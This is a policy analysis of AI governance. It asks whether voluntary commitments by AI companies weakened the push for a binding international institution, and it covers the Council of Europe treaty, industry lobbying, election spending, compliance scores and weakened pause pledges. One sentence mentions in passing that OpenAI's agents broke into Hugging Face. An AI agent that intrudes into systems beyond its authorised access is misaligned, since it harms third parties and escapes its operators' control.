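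Even if voluntary commitments reduced the pressure for a binding international institution, plenty remained. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders asked for an institution to be explored. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that in November the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution included a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

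### The treaty that governments did conclude

The Council of Europe's convention is the main counter-example to the substitution claim, because governments finished a binding treaty on AI ten months after the White House commitments. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In 2019 it set up a committee to study a legal framework, and serious negotiations began in the spring of 2023. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members took part as observers.

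The negotiators' hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. There were two models:

- **Opt-out**, which the European Commission wanted. Each government would apply the treaty to companies unless it declared an exemption.
- **Opt-in**, which the United States wanted. The treaty would cover only public bodies and companies working for them, unless a government chose to include the rest.

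Both models would have let a government leave its companies out, but opt-out would have required it to exempt them openly from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell notes that the outcome spared the United States this embarrassment.

In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The EU could give way because its AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless. The EU and many of its members preferred a weaker text that more countries would join.

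Under a compromise in the final text, governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, governments may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed ratification. Each government must declare its choice.

Hoxtell describes this as a victory for opt-in. That is broadly right, though a government that doesn't opt in still has a very vague duty to do something about private companies. The Council's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the separate approach to the private sector "a significant loophole" before the treaty's adoption. The treaty also excludes national security, but that was because EU members insisted on it, against the initial wishes of the United States.

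The first declarations show how much the choice matters. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but didn't specify any. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes all three declarations.

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to come into force. The EU signed for its 27 countries but counts as only one ratification, so unless some of them join separately, the three will have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Hoxtell thinks American ratification is highly unlikely under Trump.

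Two years without entry into force isn't unusual. The Council's convention on cybercrime had the same requirement and took about two years and seven months. But for now, the treaty resembles a voluntary commitment more than its title suggests. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's argument that the treaty is "expressive hard law", meaning its binding form lets governments show support before its institutions exist. Signatories get credit immediately, and until they ratify, they only have to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. If voluntary promises can satisfy demand for regulation, signing a treaty without ratifying it might satisfy it too.

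### Did anyone use the promises to keep companies out?

The White House commitments were probably not a main argument for limiting the scope of the international AI treaty. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (6 June 2023) reported that the United States had been trying to do so "as of day one". The commitments came more than six weeks after that article, so the American position can't have come from them.

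The idea that voluntary self-regulation could complement or even replace binding measures goes back at least to 2021, when some respondents argued for it in the Council's consultation of interested groups. Most respondents supported a binding treaty, and the Council went ahead with one.

In Hoxtell's account, American officials explained their position by pointing to the state of domestic law, and he doesn't report that they mentioned the companies' promises. Companies didn't emphasize the promises much either. Their attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the negotiators released a working draft in July 2023. Hoxtell's explanation is that company representatives could see that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. American companies expected no new regulation from it, and European ones faced the AI Act anyway. This is a simpler explanation than a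 link to the White House commitments, which date from the same month.

This evidence doesn't cover what was said in the closed group where government delegates drafted the text, because they didn't want their positions made public. Someone there could have cited the companies' promises, especially during the stalemate of January 2024, when the promises were six months old and well known. Even so, the promises would have supported a position that the United States already held.

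The convention therefore counts against the broad substitution claim that governments lose interest in binding rules once companies make voluntary commitments. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about frontier AI, because it creates no inspectorate and its weakest duties concern private companies, where strict rules would have overlapped most with those commitments. The timing suggests that American domestic politics caused this gap and that the commitments covered the same area by coincidence.

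### Which explanations leave room for the substitution claim?

| Explanation | What it predicts without the promises | How the substitution claim could still be true | Where it makes the claim unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China rivalry | No strong agency with both countries in it | The promises discouraged an agency among allies | A global agency or treaty with inspections |
| The US Congress | An American signature at most, without ratification | The promises made a domestic law, and so a treaty, less likely | American membership of a strong institution |
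| Disagreement about risks | A scientific panel and perhaps a vague framework treaty | The promises removed the urgency of settling the disagreement | The lack of specific international duties |
| No agreed verification | No inspectorate, though possibly a treaty without one | The promises reduced interest in paying for verification research | An agency modelled on the IAEA |
| Slow diplomacy | Negotiations under way, but no working agency by late 2026 | The promises delayed the start of talks | The lack of a finished institution, but not the lack of talks |
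| Other non-binding outputs | The same fall in demand, perhaps a smaller one | The promises helped to produce the G7 code and gave the safety institutes access | Any fall in demand that these outputs would have caused on their own |

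## What did the companies stand to gain?

Voluntary commitments let the companies keep deciding when to release a model, which was probably their biggest gain. Most of the leading developers lobbied against at least one binding law between 2022 and 2026, though several also asked for binding rules. The lobbying on record concerned European and American laws and rarely a treaty.

### What a binding institution could have cost

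OpenAI's leaders themselves described most of the burdens that binding oversight would place on companies. In the 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability.

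Of these powers, the power to delay a release would probably cost a company the most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model earns $500 million a month until rivals catch up ten months later. If only this company has to wait three months for a licence, it loses $1.5 billion. If its rivals have to wait too, it loses much less, because its ten-month lead starts later. So a company that expects to need a licence has a commercial reason to want every company to need one, and an international agency would come closer to achieving that than a law in one state.

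The wait could also be open-ended. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary on American policy, argues that officials without an agreed safety standard will refuse every request to release a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. A developer in that position can't get approval by making its model safer, because nobody has said how safe it needs to be.

Inspections would cost less but could expose secrets, such as how a company trains its models. A limit on computing power could leave a company unable to fully use a data centre it had paid for.

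Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it would face a different cost. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Lawfare, would have states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI and use export controls on chips and cloud computing against countries that did not join. Nvidia would lose customers in those countries even if none of its own models needed a licence.

### What the promises offered instead

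The promises imposed hardly any of these burdens. Companies could release a model without anyone's approval, and the texts contained no penalties. The companies also had a say in the wording, most obviously in 2026, when Zuckerberg reportedly circulated a draft of the accord before the White House lunch.

A weak promise can give an industry most of the protection from strict regulation that a demanding one would. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations based on the environmental experiments he ran with Monin and Tomz. When companies did nothing, supporters of strict regulation dominated in 68% of cases. That share fell to 4% when the whole industry adopted demanding standards and to 16% when it adopted weak ones. Weak standards therefore reduced it by 52 percentage points, compared with 64 for demanding standards. In the plastic packaging example, the demanding standard was 70% recycled content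 in containers and the weak one was 30%, so an industry that cared only about avoiding regulation would presumably choose 30%.

AI companies could not count on the same benefit, because their promises never covered the whole industry. But the result suggests that they would gain more by recruiting other signatories than by promising more.

The value of a good reputation is harder to judge. Malhotra notes evidence that consumers care mostly about price and little about companies' good deeds. AI companies may depend more on trust, since they want to sell to banks, hospitals and governments. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical leadership will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it. On that view, a safety promise is partly a way to increase sales.

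The companies also gained influence over future standards. The Cato Institute points out that the 2026 accord might become an industry standard that courts treat almost as law, and that smaller companies had no say in it. A signatory could therefore help write the standard by which a court later judges its competitors. The external audits could also help a signatory in court, because if its model causes damage, a good audit is evidence that the company was not negligent.

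### How a promise can expose a company

A company that makes a public promise also gives regulators something to enforce. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that the 2023 commitments strengthened the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. She expected the promised tests and reports to produce extensive documentation that the agency could use as evidence.

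Deception would be easiest to prove if a company claimed outside experts had tested a model when they hadn't, and much harder to prove if the company had tested the model badly.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It gets an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks it. The best-known example is Facebook, now Meta, which the FTC accused in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook accepted an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

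Companies that break their commitments do face legal risk, but enforcement is slow, and a company can reduce the risk by promising less. A promise to have two named laboratories test every model would be fairly easy to enforce, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer a vague word like "robust".

The companies' legal exposure may grow as they sell shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do so in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Investors who lose money can sue a listed company that misled them, and they might well cite a safety promise if an accident made its share price fall.

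American companies also had some legal protection against binding rules. Nonnecke notes that a court struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because the law compelled them to speak. An AI law that compelled companies to open their data and models might meet the same objection. She counts this in favour of the voluntary commitments, since companies can't challenge their own promises in court. But this protection also gave companies less to fear from some disclosure laws, and so less reason to make voluntary commitments to prevent them.

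### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The best documentary evidence of lobbying comes from European Commission records that Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category that carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper.

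The company asked for several changes:

- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high risk if it produced text or images people could mistake for human work.
- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should not count as high risk.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

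OpenAI also described its own safeguards, called its approach "industry-leading", and said it was concerned the law might still cover all its general-purpose systems. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read this as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a fair reading of the paper's structure, but according to Perrigo's source at the Commission, OpenAI's employees did not explicitly say in person that the company's own efforts justified lighter rules. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views.

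The paper shows that OpenAI was willing to cite voluntary safeguards when it argued about a law, but not why the company signed the White House commitments ten months later. OpenAI also wanted a narrower law rather than no law.

Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that use AI for risky purposes, not on those that build the general model. There is a respectable case for this. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of regulating uses say this leaves developers free to experiment, while advocates of regulating models say their approach leaves users free to apply the technology. But rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models, and the companies that bear them are often smaller than Google or Microsoft.

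### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a closer test, because the companies had already made their promises by 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters. The state could have sued developers, but they would not have needed a licence.

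OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 a few months after signing the Seoul commitments. The bill overlapped with much of that text, but it also exposed companies to lawsuits and denied them the final say on what was reasonable. Leufer had complained in 2023 that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and then refused to accept them as a legal minimum. His complaint fits OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 better than it fits the European paper.

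OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, and that California's SB 1047 could drive talent out of the state. Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

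### The campaign to override state laws

After SB 1047, the argument moved to federal pre-emption, in which Congress would override state laws. This would be especially valuable to companies if Congress put little in place of those laws, because voluntary promises would then be nearly the only rules left.

The companies complained mainly about the number of different rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" of state rules that could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked him to align California's approach with national and emerging global standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Its chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to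 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions.

The campaign went badly in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

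Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these moves is a statute that overrides state law. But Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law two years after Musk had supported another state's. The Justice Department also sued, and Colorado replaced the law with a milder one before any court ruled.

By December 2026 the industry's public position had softened a little. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes CCIA's president as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wants a consistent national approach. By then the main House bill on frontier models was changing in a way that would let stricter state laws survive.

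### Election spending in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, competed over AI policy in the congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

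Leading the Future raised $125 million, and Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to the network's nonprofit arm on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Amodei himself gave $1 million.

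The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Bores lost after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but its president, Brockman, helped fund a campaign against an author of that law. He gave the money as an individual, so it is not strictly OpenAI's spending. But he also co-wrote the 2023 essay calling for international inspections and signed the 2026 accord for the company, which makes it a bit hard to treat the donations as unrelated to OpenAI's interests.

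Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt the White House's pre-emption plan. But the network has supported some rules on privacy and protecting children.

### When companies asked for binding rules

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The agency would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to the summary of his testimony accompanying Perrigo's article. Nine days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed licences for highly capable models. Google preferred to give the work to existing agencies.

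OpenAI's essay on an international authority, published between the two, contains the best evidence that some companies saw promises as a route to binding rules. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the authority's likely requirements, and that individual countries could follow. The White House commitments came two months later and fit the first step quite well.

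But the essay committed OpenAI to very little at the time. It said the world would "eventually" need the authority, and it proposed exempting models below a high threshold from licences and audits. It described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI could therefore ask for strict control of superintelligence and light treatment of ChatGPT without contradicting itself.

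In June 2026 OpenAI published a more specific plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which argued that the world needed more than voluntary commitments. It proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could deploy the model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). That is a large retreat from the licence Altman had asked for in 2023, since a licence keeps a model that fails off the market. Under the 2026 plan, a company could release a model even if the government found a serious problem with it.

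OpenAI would also help design the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that several of the dangers have no agreed tests, and that OpenAI proposed having a federal centre develop them later with the companies it would be measuring. The plan also used the term "severe risk" without defining it. Regulators would probably need the companies' help with the tests, since the companies know their models best, but this would also let the companies influence how hard the tests are to pass.

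On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned in December. The company wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. Lehane wrote that industry standards should complement mandatory safeguards, not replace them.

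Lehane also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them. The legislature had already passed all four when Lehane endorsed them, and Newsom signed two the same day.

OpenAI had worried about a patchwork of state laws in 2025, but for at least two months it had been moving towards supporting them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar safeguards that Congress can later adopt, and presented it as groundwork for an American-led global framework.

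Three days after OpenAI's September statement, Amodei published his essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and for evaluators inside the companies. Employees of AI companies had published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. A slowdown would have cost Anthropic revenue because the company was growing quickly. The loss would be smaller if rivals slowed down too, and a public offer that depends on rivals puts less revenue at risk than an unconditional one. The offer to let in evaluators is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions, since it did not depend on anyone else.

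### How the companies differ

| Company | Support for binding rules | Resistance to binding rules | Commercial interest to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously backed the amended SB 1047; funds a group that wants stronger safeguards | Asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 | Presents itself as the safety-minded developer |
| OpenAI | Proposed licences and an international authority in 2023; asked for mandatory national rules in 2026 | Lobbied to narrow the EU's AI Act; opposed SB 1047 and a state patchwork | Has a leading model to protect and a share sale to prepare |
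| Google | Preferred that existing agencies regulate AI | Lobbied on the AI Act; opposed SB 1047 | Puts AI into products that billions of people use |
| Microsoft | Backed licences for highly capable models in 2023 | Lobbied to move the AI Act's duties onto users of AI | Sells computing power and other companies' models |
| Meta | Little on record | Opposed SB 1047; set up its own super PACs in 2025 to resist state rules | Has published the weights of many models, which makes later control difficult |
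| Nvidia | Little on record | Opposed limits on chip exports | Sells chips to most of the others |

Nvidia's interest became more urgent in late 2026, when members of Congress from both parties pushed for stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The company signed the White House promises in 2023 and 2026, but they deal with models, not chip sales, so they restricted its business very little.

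### Three readings of the companies' motives

The companies may have made promises to head off binding rules. If so, we would expect them to resist laws that resembled those promises, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with SB 1047. This explanation fits Meta best, because it made the promises and has hardly ever asked for a binding rule. It fits OpenAI less well after June 2026, when the company publicly argued that promises were inadequate. OpenAI may have changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It may also have concluded that a law was coming and that it would have more influence over the law by supporting it.

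Critics close to the White House prefer a second reading. According to NDTV, they argue that leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The arithmetic is plausible. If a safety audit costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. (Again, these numbers are invented.)

But OpenAI asked for rules covering only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and leaving out startups. A company trying to burden small rivals would ask for a lower threshold. The second reading is more plausible for large rivals, such as a developer that publishes its weights and can't withdraw a model after an audit finds a problem, and for small companies about to grow past the threshold. Anthropic's record fits this reading about as well as it fits a sincere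 belief in regulation, and its public statements don't show which is right.

The third reading is that companies supported distant international bodies while they resisted laws that were about to take effect. OpenAI's record makes it possible to test this:

| Date | Proposed rule | How close it was | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | Lawmakers were amending the text | Wanted general-purpose models left out |
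| May 2023 | US licensing agency | An idea | Proposed it |
| May 2023 | International authority | An idea for later | Proposed it |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Near its final vote | Opposed it |
| August 2025 | State rules in California | Legislature in session | Wanted them to match national standards |
| June 2026 | Mandatory federal tests | OpenAI's own plan | Proposed them, without a veto on release |
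| September 2026 | Four California bills | Passed, awaiting signature | Endorsed them |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | Congress had three months left | Asked Congress to act |

From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI proposed strict rules that were far from being enacted and resisted milder ones that were close to passing. In September 2026 it broke this pattern by endorsing California bills that were about to become law. NDTV described a federal law as "a tall order" in a divided Washington, so asking Congress to act was still fairly safe.

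OpenAI has an innocent explanation for the earlier pattern. The distant proposals covered future systems that it considered dangerous, while the nearby laws covered systems it considered ordinary. It also wanted rules that bound all its rivals, which no state can provide. If this explanation is right, OpenAI should still have wanted licences once its models became dangerous. By June 2026, its models were far more capable, but it was asking for tests that a company could fail and still release the product. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although OpenAI's leaders did not specify in 2023 which model would cross their threshold.

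The third reading is therefore the best short description of OpenAI before 2026. It fits Anthropic and Meta poorly, because Anthropic supported some nearby laws and Meta showed little interest even in distant institutions. The industry had no single strategy, and the companies and their backers spent tens of millions of dollars on their disagreements.

### Why an interest doesn't prove an effect

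The companies gained from the lack of an international agency, but that alone is almost no evidence that they prevented one, because companies can benefit from things they didn't cause.

OpenAI may have changed the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, but it is hard to know how much of the change would have happened without its seven-page document. Parliament left out the amendment that OpenAI disliked, and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for". However, Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and some European governments had their own reasons to protect local developers. Parliament also added a separate set of duties for foundation models, so its version still regulated the companies that build them.

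It is also hard to tell how much lobbying influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Large companies had lobbied against the bill, but several prominent Democrats in Congress had opposed it too. Newsom's stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used in risky settings.

Election wins are even weaker evidence, because donors choose whom to support. Two of the Senate candidates whom Leading the Future backed were front-runners, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A group that backs front-runners will win most of its races even if its money changes nothing. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

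The industry also had clear failures, which suggest that a strong interest and heavy spending were not enough to get the result it wanted. It had money and a friendly president but still lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina and lost. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

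There is even less evidence that companies influenced decisions about a treaty. The European papers come closest to showing that a company changed lawmakers' minds, but they concern a regional law. In September 2026, when Trump rejected international control of AI, OpenAI was publicly asking for compatible international standards.

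## Were the promises kept, and did any become law?

Companies have kept some of their promises and broken at least one, and the public cannot check many others. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework became a legal duty for large developers in California in January 2026, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The European Union also expects a framework from developers of the most advanced models, but no international body can require one.

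Companies that keep their promises do part of the work of an international institution. If every developer tested its models properly and held back the dangerous ones, inspectors would find less to correct, and their absence would matter less. A promise that becomes law is a step towards binding rules, although a law in one state or region covers much less than a treaty.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

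*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the commitments. The promise on red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: internal testing, external testing, and coverage of all the listed dangers.

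The researchers then looked for evidence in documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

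| Promise or part of a promise | Result | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies did | It also helps to sell the model |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Average of 92% | Many companies got full marks because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Average of 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
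| Protect model weights | Average of 17% | Eleven companies scored zero; details could help a thief |
| Share risk information with government | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Test for all the listed dangers | 2 of 16 companies | Again OpenAI and Anthropic |

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped their business. Bug bounties are a partial exception, because half the companies showed no evidence of offering one, even though a company benefits from advertising a reward for finding flaws.

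The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may help its members keep their promises, but their scores could also reflect that they are among the largest developers and all signed in the first group, in July 2023. The only other company in that group, Inflection, scored 37%. That would fit an effect of the Forum, but Inflection is a poor test because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024.

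Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score partly measures what a company would have done anyway. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, so outsiders can see what changed because of it.

### Why a zero doesn't prove a broken promise

A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence. Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish anything. A company could run a strict programme against insider threats and not disclose it, because a description would help spies. It might also have given the government information it isn't allowed to make public.

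The scores on weight security show how much this matters. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia all scored zero at the end of 2024. All three published safety frameworks in early 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found measures for protecting weights in each of them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies may have introduced the measures in 2025, or they may have had them all along. (METR recorded what the frameworks contain, which is not the same as checking that the weights are safe.)

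The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

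The 53% figure is a fairly good measure of how much of the companies' compliance the public can confirm, but it is not really a compliance rate. An inspectorate would be useful mainly for checking what the public can't, because inspectors could look at a company's security arrangements without publishing them, which no outside researcher can do.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it included publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in the version closest to the summit, lists 11 of the 20 signatories as having published one, including xAI, which had published only a draft.

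Nvidia followed within weeks, since METR counted 12 companies in March 2025. The number then stopped growing. METR's list from late 2025 has the same 12:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI
- **Published something related:** IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices
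- **Not published:** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) judges IBM and Samsung more strictly and concludes that eight of the 20 companies failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The best available count of companies that honoured the commitment is therefore still 12 of 20.

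A missing framework is much closer to a proven breach than a score of zero for weight security, because a framework that nobody can find has not been published. A company might reply that it no longer trains frontier models and so has nothing to put in a framework. That could excuse Inflection, but it is less convincing for Mistral or Z.ai, which kept releasing new models.

### Do the frameworks set real limits?

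Most frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a certain ability, the company adds certain safeguards, and in some frameworks it stops if the safeguards aren't good enough.

In December 2025 METR checked which elements appeared in the 12 frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Seoul signatories had promised all three. Only six companies were on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the signatories had published a framework with all the main parts of the limit they had agreed to.

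Some of the thresholds are fairly concrete. Several companies set one at a model that could help someone with limited training make a biological weapon. G42 refers to a person with only introductory biology experience, and OpenAI to a novice with a basic technical background. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is sensible because a company that compared each new model with last year's could let the danger grow gradually without ever crossing its threshold.

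But OpenAI's threshold also depends on whether the help is "meaningful", and Anthropic's on whether the model can "significantly" help, so two honest teams could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Other frameworks regulate who decides more than what they may decide. Nvidia's requires a model in the highest risk category to have a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, and gives the company's own ethics committee as the example. That step includes no rule for when the committee must refuse.

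Counting a framework's elements can also make it look stronger than it is. METR, which recorded whether each framework contains conditions for halting a release, lists xAI among the companies that have them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who judged whether such conditions would change anything, found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. They said this made its thresholds effectively non-binding.

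Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave the same 12 companies' frameworks low scores on 65 weighted criteria. They mainly objected that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

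The Future of Life Institute had seven experts, including Robert Trager, who led the 2023 proposal to certify countries, grade nine companies. Anthropic got the best grade for its safety framework, a B−, and the report concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". The institute campaigns for strict rules, so its verdict isn't surprising, but Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

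### How Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from February 2026 or later.

The most important change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

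There is a reasonable argument for this. If Anthropic stops and a less careful company carries on, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, and Anthropic has less influence over what happens next. A unilateral pause might then only change who is ahead.

If every company promises to pause only when it has a significant lead, none has to pause in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Suppose three companies are level and each finds its new model too dangerous. None has to pause, although all three would have paused under the old rule.

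According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four made their pledges depend on what competitors do. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had contained every part of the Seoul limit. Some of these changes may predate METR's count, which recorded whether a condition existed but not how easily a company could escape it.

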